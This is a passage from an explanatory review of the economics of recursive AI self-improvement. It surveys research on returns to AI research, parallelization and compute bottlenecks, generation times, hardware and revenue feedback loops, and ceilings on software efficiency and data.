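A constant λ means that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the workforce already is. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, disputes this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a team trying to cut production costs at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

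AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten the chain of steps within each run. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. A company can't avoid these sequences by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be far too many versions to store, let alone test.

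Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. The effective amount of research labour is then either the raw amount or the amount that these tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. The outcome depends on how fast the tools improve:

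- If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress but the pace won't keep rising.

This correction can only make predicted progress slower than in the standard model. Progress still fizzles out if r is below 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

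How much it matters is an open question. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with everything existing copies know and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

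Trammell suggests an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to solve it. They could then see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. Because the problem and the time are fixed, the experiment would separate the limits of working in parallel from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that are mixed together in historical data.

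### How long each cycle takes

In the standard model, software improves continuously, and if r is above 1, its quality becomes infinite at a definite date. In the accelerating case above, that date is about 19 months after the start and less than two months after the ninth doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. People who use such models expect some other factor to govern growth before then, and his paper examines what that might be.

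His main answer is the generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. An AI has to design, build and test an improvement before the improvement can help with the next one. In the continuous model, these steps are infinitely short.

Suppose the level of software starts at 1, and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The level is 2 after the first cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million after the next four. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the level is finite at every date. If the software instead improves continuously under the same rule, its level reaches infinity by the end of the first cycle.

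Ord proves that when improvement comes in cycles, growth can become infinite by some date only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would all finish within two years, but cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would go on forever, because their total length grows without limit. How much improvement each cycle adds hardly matters, as long as total improvement rises without limit. A strong feedback loop therefore normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which is a rare special case in continuous models.

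The cycles seem very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI better at research, and improving them alone would soon stop helping. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord therefore expects progress to speed up while the cycles get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

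Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every cycle in the worked example took at least three months and doubled software quality once, the accelerating case would need about 29 months for nine doublings instead of 17, and its pace would settle at one and a half times today's. If every three-month cycle improved software eightfold, the pace would be four and a half times today's. Forethought expects training to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also shorten training runs.

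This correction removes the infinity and lowers the top speed, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

It also makes an explosion harder to recognise from data. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after, the standard model would suggest that it was heading for infinity. But growth rates that rise by a fixed amount each month never get there. Ord concludes that a measured r above 1 is only limited evidence of an explosion, and suggests that companies might have to report their generation times. (He uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but is otherwise a different number.)

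### Loops through hardware and money

The equation so far covers only software and holds the stock of chips fixed. But AI could also help design chips and run factories, and the money it earns could pay for more chips and factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress and automation in one research field make research in other fields more productive. In the second, a larger economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough alone.

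Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple model of growth to recent trends in AI. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure depends on this simple model, so it is best read as an illustration.

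In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a simplified test from this work. The test adds three numbers, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. The first measures the software loop and equals r under full automation. The second measures a loop in which better AI brings in money for training compute and data, which make AI more capable. The third measures a loop in which that money pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which speeds up improvements in algorithms. If r were 0.7 under full automation, the other two numbers would have to total more than 0.3 for progress to accelerate.

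This correction makes acceleration more likely, but mostly over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop because they require building data centres and factories. A smaller version of these loops already runs inside AI companies, which use the revenue from each model to buy chips for the next. Someone who thinks r is below 1 therefore has more reason to doubt a takeoff over a few months than one over several years.

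### Acceleration before full automation

The standard model describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research. A team led by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR asks whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas might get harder to find too quickly, and it isn't strictly necessary if AI adds enough to the work of a fixed number of people.

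The test multiplies three quantities: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much more capable AI becomes when software improves, and how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. If the product is above 1, the loop keeps accelerating on its own. The third quantity is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the other two and calculate how large the third would have to be for the product to exceed 1.

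They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the first part equal to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about seven points. To replace the yearly tripling of research effort, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

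Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual figure has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a year's improvement in algorithms would not quite double research effort. They call the calculation very rough. For example, if companies' research inputs have grown faster than threefold a year, software has responded less to effort than they assume, and the threshold is higher than 15 percent. But the 9 percent figure is also rising as AI systems become more useful, so the loop could cross the threshold in the near future.

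Crossing this threshold would not necessarily start a fast takeoff. The acceleration could sustain itself but be slight, as when λ is only just larger than β, or it could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts in which AI greatly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to test, until the other parts limit further progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one by a factor of 100 and can't improve the other, total compute falls by slightly less than half.

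Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on the chips already reaches 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that.

AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad abilities, which matter for the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve quickly in fields with easily checked results, such as mathematics and programming, while a lack of real-world data delayed its progress in others. Ord similarly warns that an AI could have an infinite time horizon, because it never failed at the kind of computer tasks METR uses to measure it, and still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity. Software quality could therefore double all nine times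 shown in the table while AI remained below human level in many fields.

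## Estimates of diminishing returns and compute limits from past progress

Economists estimate r from the years when people did the research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, each doubling of effort produced about 1.6 doublings of efficiency, so r was about 1.6. Published estimates for AI range from below 1 to above 1, and most ignore growth in the supply of chips over the same years.

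### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb studied diminishing returns outside AI in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Chan and colleagues' summary, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research also has easy gains that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

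Such findings imply that β is above zero, but r can still be above 1, as in the earlier example of AI researchers writing papers.

Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, only labour would grow, so the relevant r is lower than an r that counts every input.

### Estimates for AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI research. They compared existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field with the growth in the number of research papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort.

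| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.069–3.212 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The interval for language models starts just above 1. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

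Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. To combine the two, they gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. By that measure, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency tripled each year. This puts r at about 0.96, close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

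Computer chess has much better records of progress, because programs have had numerical ratings for decades. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an earlier analysis of chess that estimated r at 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. The central estimate is below 1, but chess programs are very different from language models, so this is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

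### Which way the errors point

Counting papers, or their authors, is a poor way to measure research labour. It misses much of the work of training models at companies, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort grew more slowly in academia than at the leading companies. If so, an estimate that uses only company data overstates the growth of effort and underestimates r. But outside ideas may be less useful to frontier companies because they often fail at large scale. Defining the field too broadly also counts people who contributed little, which can bias the estimate in either direction.

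Most estimates also leave out post-training, the later stages of development that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent. Leaving it out makes r look too low. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single post-training innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would.

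The usual estimates measure the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of inference, or running models. Chan and colleagues consider it unknown whether returns are similar for the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore starts from the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed level of accuracy. After an adjustment for better hardware, the compute needed fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The paper combines this figure with three slower estimates of training efficiency and divides the result by the growth in staff at the leading companies. Its central estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

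That division uses only staff, so it credits people with progress that also depended on more chips. This probably makes 1.07 too high for a period of fixed compute. In the paper's simulations, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of draws. That figure reflects the range of published inputs and isn't a forecast. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for knowing all the other inputs together.

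Estimates based on papers have the same problem, because compute grew during those years too. How much this inflates r depends on where the efficiency gains came from.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most widely used estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The paper's main calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The paper also tested versions in which the savings could vary with scale, but scale appeared to have a negligible effect.

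Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations individually made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested changes made it 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as better training data, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

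Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. In their experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated that an early transformer would have been about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2023 compute budgets. Developers also learned to divide compute better between larger models and more data, which improved efficiency another 3.7-fold at that scale. These two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured in doublings.

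The experiments are better evidence than a statistical fit to published models, because compute and algorithms improved together in the published record. But the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the 350-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. When they made the difference in scaling between the two designs up to 25 percent larger or smaller, the changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gains. Their study stops at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

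The value of r depends heavily on the choice of efficiency measure. The table shows what r would be if research effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. The first two rows use work by Gundlach and colleagues, and the rest use estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly efficiency gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | at most 1.5× | at most 0.4 |
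| Frontier-scale runs, identified innovations only | 2.1× | 0.7 |
| Main training phase, standard estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The rows cover different years, so they show the spread and are not competing estimates for one period. Even so, forecasters can agree on how fast research effort grew and put r well below or well above 1.

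The low figure for small runs doesn't apply directly to a frontier company. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, a large fixed compute budget may allow much more improvement than a small one. A company that automated its research would already have enormous data centres, and would keep all the gains that large training runs had made possible. But it would no longer have the yearly growth in scale that used to enable new kinds of gains.

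Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why the past pattern may not continue. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If enough such algorithms exist, a software-driven explosion would be easier than the historical record suggests.

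### When more researchers need more chips

The compute bottleneck argument concerns the experiments researchers must run to learn which new algorithms work. Suppose a company has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. AI increases the number of researchers to 1,000, but the company still has only enough chips for ten experiments a week.

If every advance requires one researcher and one experiment, the company still makes ten advances a week, and 990 researchers have nothing useful to do. Economists call researchers and chips perfect complements in this case. If researchers can replace experiments with careful thought, researchers and chips are substitutes, and progress speeds up many times over. In a common intermediate case, each additional researcher helps, but less than the one before. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in that case, 100 times as many researchers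 would produce about 4.6 times as much research effort.

Ho and Whitfill applied this intermediate case to their own results. If experimental compute stays fixed and has two-thirds of the weight, r falls to a third of its value. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimates for the other two fields fall to about 0.4. Even at the upper ends of their intervals, only the estimate for language models would stay above 1.

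The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers can replace chips. It is 0 when the two are perfect complements and 1 in the intermediate case. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

Even if software progress has a maximum speed, that speed could be high enough for a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing.

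### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. If σ is 2 and wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is zero, it won't change the ratio.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. This gives only 27 observations, one per company per year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job sites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute in a company's published models. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

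When they treated raw compute as the input to research, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, and counted how many such experiments a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers near-perfect complements.

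The answer changes because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies responded to cheaper chips by using far more of them per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as would be expected if researchers need large experiments.

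Whitfill and Wu calculate that a software-driven explosion is implausible if compute and research labor are complements. Growth could then become explosive only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case even a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion. If compute and labor are good substitutes, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. The raw-compute estimate uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The raw-compute estimate also fell from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

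The result for frontier experiments has a more basic weakness, which is that it assumes research compute is always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with about 90 percent going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but no public data show whether it did.

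### Whether small experiments are enough

People who doubt the compute bottleneck reply that researchers rarely need to test an idea at full size. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research could make these extrapolations better. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier compute gives a reliable answer, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas.

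Such a fixed advantage would raise the pace of research once, but Whitfill and Wu show that it would not change the condition for an explosion. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that each generation learned more from the same chips. They could also choose their experiments more carefully or find improvements that need no experiments. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for a large early speed-up than for continued acceleration.

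More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on models of a fixed ability, because each experiment needs less compute. Forethought counts on this effect. But greater efficiency doesn't allow more experiments close to the frontier. A company that can train a model with half the compute will usually use all of its compute to train a better one, and the next experiment then has to match the better model.

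The history of scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data, gives some support to both sides. Early scaling laws came from small models and led developers to train large models on too little data. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments. But when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their own small models, they estimated that transformers had an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, fairly close to an earlier estimate of 60-fold. Tests at several small sizes can evidently reveal how an advantage grows with scale, which a test at one small size may miss. An idea that performs worse at small scale and better at large scale would still be hard to find this way.

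### Experiments and data that could decide it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. If groups with few chips did nearly as well as groups with many, compute would be a weak constraint. They also suggest finding new algorithms in small training runs and testing how many still work in large ones. Another experiment would measure how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better training data, since progress that comes mostly from data could be limited by a shortage of it.

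Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well as compute, ideally by assigning random amounts of each to teams inside a company. Using AI workers instead of people would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to survey research managers, asking how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If either change alone would add 10 percent to progress but both together would double it, researchers and compute are strong complements. If doubling the researchers alone would nearly double progress, compute is not yet much of a constraint. However, the answers would describe only current conditions, and full automation would increase labour by far more than a doubling.

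The most informative experiment would hold a team's chips fixed, greatly increase its AI labour and check whether improvements continued at the same rate. The team would then have to test its best results in a training run close to the size of the company's largest. Only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

Companies could narrow the range of estimates for r sooner by publishing ordinary records of how fast their training and inference efficiency has risen since 2024, how many of their staff do research, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standardised reports on AI research, and they list this division of spending among the figures needed to estimate r.

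## How high the ceiling on AI improvement might be

If r is above 1, AI progress speeds up, but not forever, because no program can become infinitely efficient. People who argue about how high the ceiling is often have different limits in mind. Some mean the best software that a given set of chips could run. Others mean how much AI can learn from the data and feedback it has, or how much extra intelligence could achieve when experiments take time. AI could reach one of these limits while still far from the others.

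### How efficient software can become

The growth model treats β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find, as a constant, but it can't be constant near a limit. If a calculation needs at least a billion operations and the best program uses two billion, researchers can double its efficiency only once, however many of them there are. *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, a short guide to the debate, mentions the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of AI with compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a chip. An optimising compiler can compile its own source code and become faster, but repeating this soon stops helping.

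The table adds a limit to the accelerating case from the growth model, where r is 1.39. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 24 percent less time than the one before, until progress stops abruptly at the limit.

| Greatest possible improvement | Doublings | Time at today's pace | Time in the accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3 | 13.5 months | 10.5 months |
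| 1,000-fold | 10 | 45 months | 17.7 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20 | 90 months | 18.9 months |

The ceiling on improvement matters as much as r. If AI can improve only 8-fold, the loop saves three months, and few people outside the company would notice. The same loop fits seven and a half years of progress into about a year and a half if there is room for a millionfold improvement.

The last row is too fast to be realistic, since the final ten doublings take about five weeks. If every doubling took at least three months because of the time needed to train a model, the millionfold improvement would take 62 months. A high ceiling produces a fast takeoff only if the cycles are short or each one brings a large improvement.

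A distant limit could also slow progress long before AI reaches it. Suppose r fell by the same amount with every doubling, from 1.39 at the start to zero at a limit 20 doublings away. Then r would drop below 1 during the sixth doubling, when software was only about 50 times better than at the start, and progress would slow from then on.

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how much AI software could improve before reaching its limit in a 2025 paper for Forethought, "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?". They judged that once AI could do all AI research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient, or 20 to 53 doublings. They equated this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, with better software and more chips together increasing effective training compute about tenfold a year.

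Davidson and Houlden combined this range with estimates of r and of the initial jump in research speed, and assumed that returns worsen as software nears the limit. They estimated a probability of about 60 percent that a software-driven intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about 20 percent that it would fit more than ten years of progress into less than one. At a tenfold gain per year, ten years of progress is a ten-billion-fold improvement, which would be impossible if the ceiling were at the low end of their range, whatever the value of r.

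Their range depends partly on a comparison with the human brain. In a 2020 report for the grant maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that a computer could probably match the brain with about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a person who becomes an expert in thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds, has used about 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs already use more than 10^26. If the comparison is fair, humans learn at least a hundred times as efficiently as today's AI, which shows that such efficiency is possible.

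The brain is probably not the best possible learner. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and learns from what one person can see and read. Evolution could improve it only through small changes that helped our ancestors reproduce. Engineers have none of these restrictions, which is why Davidson and Houlden placed the limit well above human learning efficiency.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The methods Carlsmith considered gave estimates for the brain from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. At the top of that range, a person's learning would take about 10^26 operations, and most of the gap with current AI would disappear. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. Chips may also be badly suited to whatever method the brain uses. The estimate of how far software could go beyond the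 brain is even more speculative, because nobody has such a learner to study.

Some researchers treat the brain's efficiency as an engineering target. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build AI that keeps learning from experience. They describe their goal in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* as a trillion-parameter model that runs on 20 watts. Success would probably require new hardware as well as new software, so it would not show how much AI can still improve on existing chips.

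In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that reaching the software limit would not necessarily end the takeoff, because the slower feedback loops through chip design and chip production could still speed up progress and eventually make it very fast. They also expect power to be less concentrated in this case, because chip production involves many countries and industries, while a single company could carry out a software explosion.

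### Whether current methods can get there

A high limit on AI improvement won't help researchers much if they can't find a way to approach it. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asks three researchers what technical reason might prevent the world from being full of superintelligent AI in 2036. The three are John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer at Zyphra, which develops open-source models; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten.

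O'Neill wondered how far current methods are from the best learner that a chip could run. He doubted what he described as the common view, that once AI is even 0.1 percent better than every human researcher, a company can run hundreds of thousands of fast copies and overcome every other bottleneck. He thought the copies might be unable to find the next big idea. He compared AI with Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which looks like a smooth trend but required many separate inventions. Language models have a similar history. When the gains from training on more text began to shrink, developers made new gains by adding reinforcement learning.

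O'Neill wasn't sure that models trained with today's methods could make another such invention if the next step needed one, and he thought progress might then level off. In the abridged Chinese translation of the conversation that 张 published in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill adds that researchers might have to abandon neural networks and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters during training. More copies of a language model would not necessarily help if the answer were that far from anything they had learned.

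Patel replied that deep learning has advanced so much since 2012 that it would be strange if progress stopped just before AI overtook human researchers. He noted that the ratings of chess programs rose steadily from the 1980s, yet human experts went from always winning to never winning as the programs passed through the human range. Millidge thought AI was already close to that range, so he agreed that it would have to level off soon to avoid overtaking people in the same way. He thought strict regulation was a more likely reason for an uneventful 2036 than any technical obstacle.

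This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to remain below human level, but it doesn't fully answer O'Neill. Progress could also level off slightly above the best human researchers, in which case AI would do the research but never become far better than people. Chess programs surpassed humans by so much because they had a lot of room to improve beyond human level.

The episode's subtitle is "We're nowhere near the ceiling", with no indication of who said it or what kind of ceiling they meant. It can't be the view of all three guests, because O'Neill described how current methods might reach a ceiling.

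Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, also considers current methods a constraint but is more hopeful about escaping it. In an interview that 许 reports in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he calls the transformer the bottleneck. He thinks it has lasted about a decade largely because alternatives were so hard to test. Researchers had to write difficult code, then persuade a company to commit scarce compute to a larger trial, and many ideas were dropped along the way. AI agents now make the code easy to produce. Tworek says that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make it 30 times as fast.

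Tworek's argument answers O'Neill only if researchers already have promising designs but lack the means to test them. He concedes that today's agents are poor at open-ended exploration and at forming precise hypotheses, although he expects AI to automate the whole research cycle within about two years. He also has a stake in the answer because he founded a company, Core Automation, to look for new designs this way.

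### What AI can learn from data and feedback

Language models originally improved in part because developers trained them on more and more text from the web. Vedder explains in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that nearly every new page added something a model had not seen, even if only a new kind of typing mistake. But the supply of web text is limited, and in 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such text the "fossil fuel" of training. Much of it is also useless. One widely used collection shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes when researchers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and similar material.

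The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if they kept enlarging their training sets. Progress has continued because developers found other things to train on.

The most successful substitute is a task whose result a computer can check. For example, a model can write many mathematics problems and try to solve them, and the developer then trains the next model only on the solutions that pass a check. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a model can produce training examples that are better than its typical work. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries many actions in a simulated environment and receives a reward when it succeeds. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI news site Transformer, recounts that DeepMind's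 AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours of training.

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data and training environments from outside suppliers. They also use some of their own compute, by some guesses around 20 percent, to produce data. Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that recent progress came mainly from this enormous supply of task-specific data, and much less from models learning more from each example. If he is right, AI gets better at whatever people build data for, and each field has its own ceiling until someone builds data for it.

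By November Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of only seven, each with a prize of a million dollars.

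Ord objects that mathematics involves more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but concludes that those abilities may matter less than people thought, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

He thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a list of solved problems mostly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies want models that are more capable or cheaper to train, and are willing to use methods that nobody understands. An AI that works through thousands of modest ideas and combines findings from different fields would therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

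Patel gives the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Before the 2017 paper, many researchers had identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to process text in parallel and pass information across long passages. On this account, the most important design in modern AI was a combination of available ideas, the kind of discovery AI now makes in mathematics. But the example benefits from hindsight. In 2015, researchers had many other ideas that looked just as promising, and someone would have had to test those too.

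The main weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that ideas in AI research take more compute to test. Checking a proof takes little compute, and a correct proof stays correct. A company has to run an experiment to check a new training method, so a compute bottleneck would limit this feedback too. AI's success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that it can master the reasoning in AI research, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would make progress.

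Some of the most important steps also had no obvious test beforehand. In 张's translation, O'Neill separates research with a clear goal, such as lowering a model's error rate, from research to find out what the goal should be. DeepMind hoped to reach general intelligence through games, while Alec Radford at OpenAI trained models to predict the next word of a large body of text. Getting better at the first approach could not have led anyone to the second.

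Schulman recalled that people in OpenAI's early days doubted that predicting text would lead to intelligence. The interesting parts of language seemed to account for so little of the prediction error that random noise would drown them out. The doubters were wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about what a training method can never achieve. But the story also supports O'Neill's argument, because experts had a good case against the right goal, and an AI that learned from their judgement might have rejected it too.

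### Whether the lessons carry over to other fields

Training on mathematics and code can produce AI far beyond human ability in most fields only if what it learns also helps in other fields. Law and medicine have few answers that a computer can check, and a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail.

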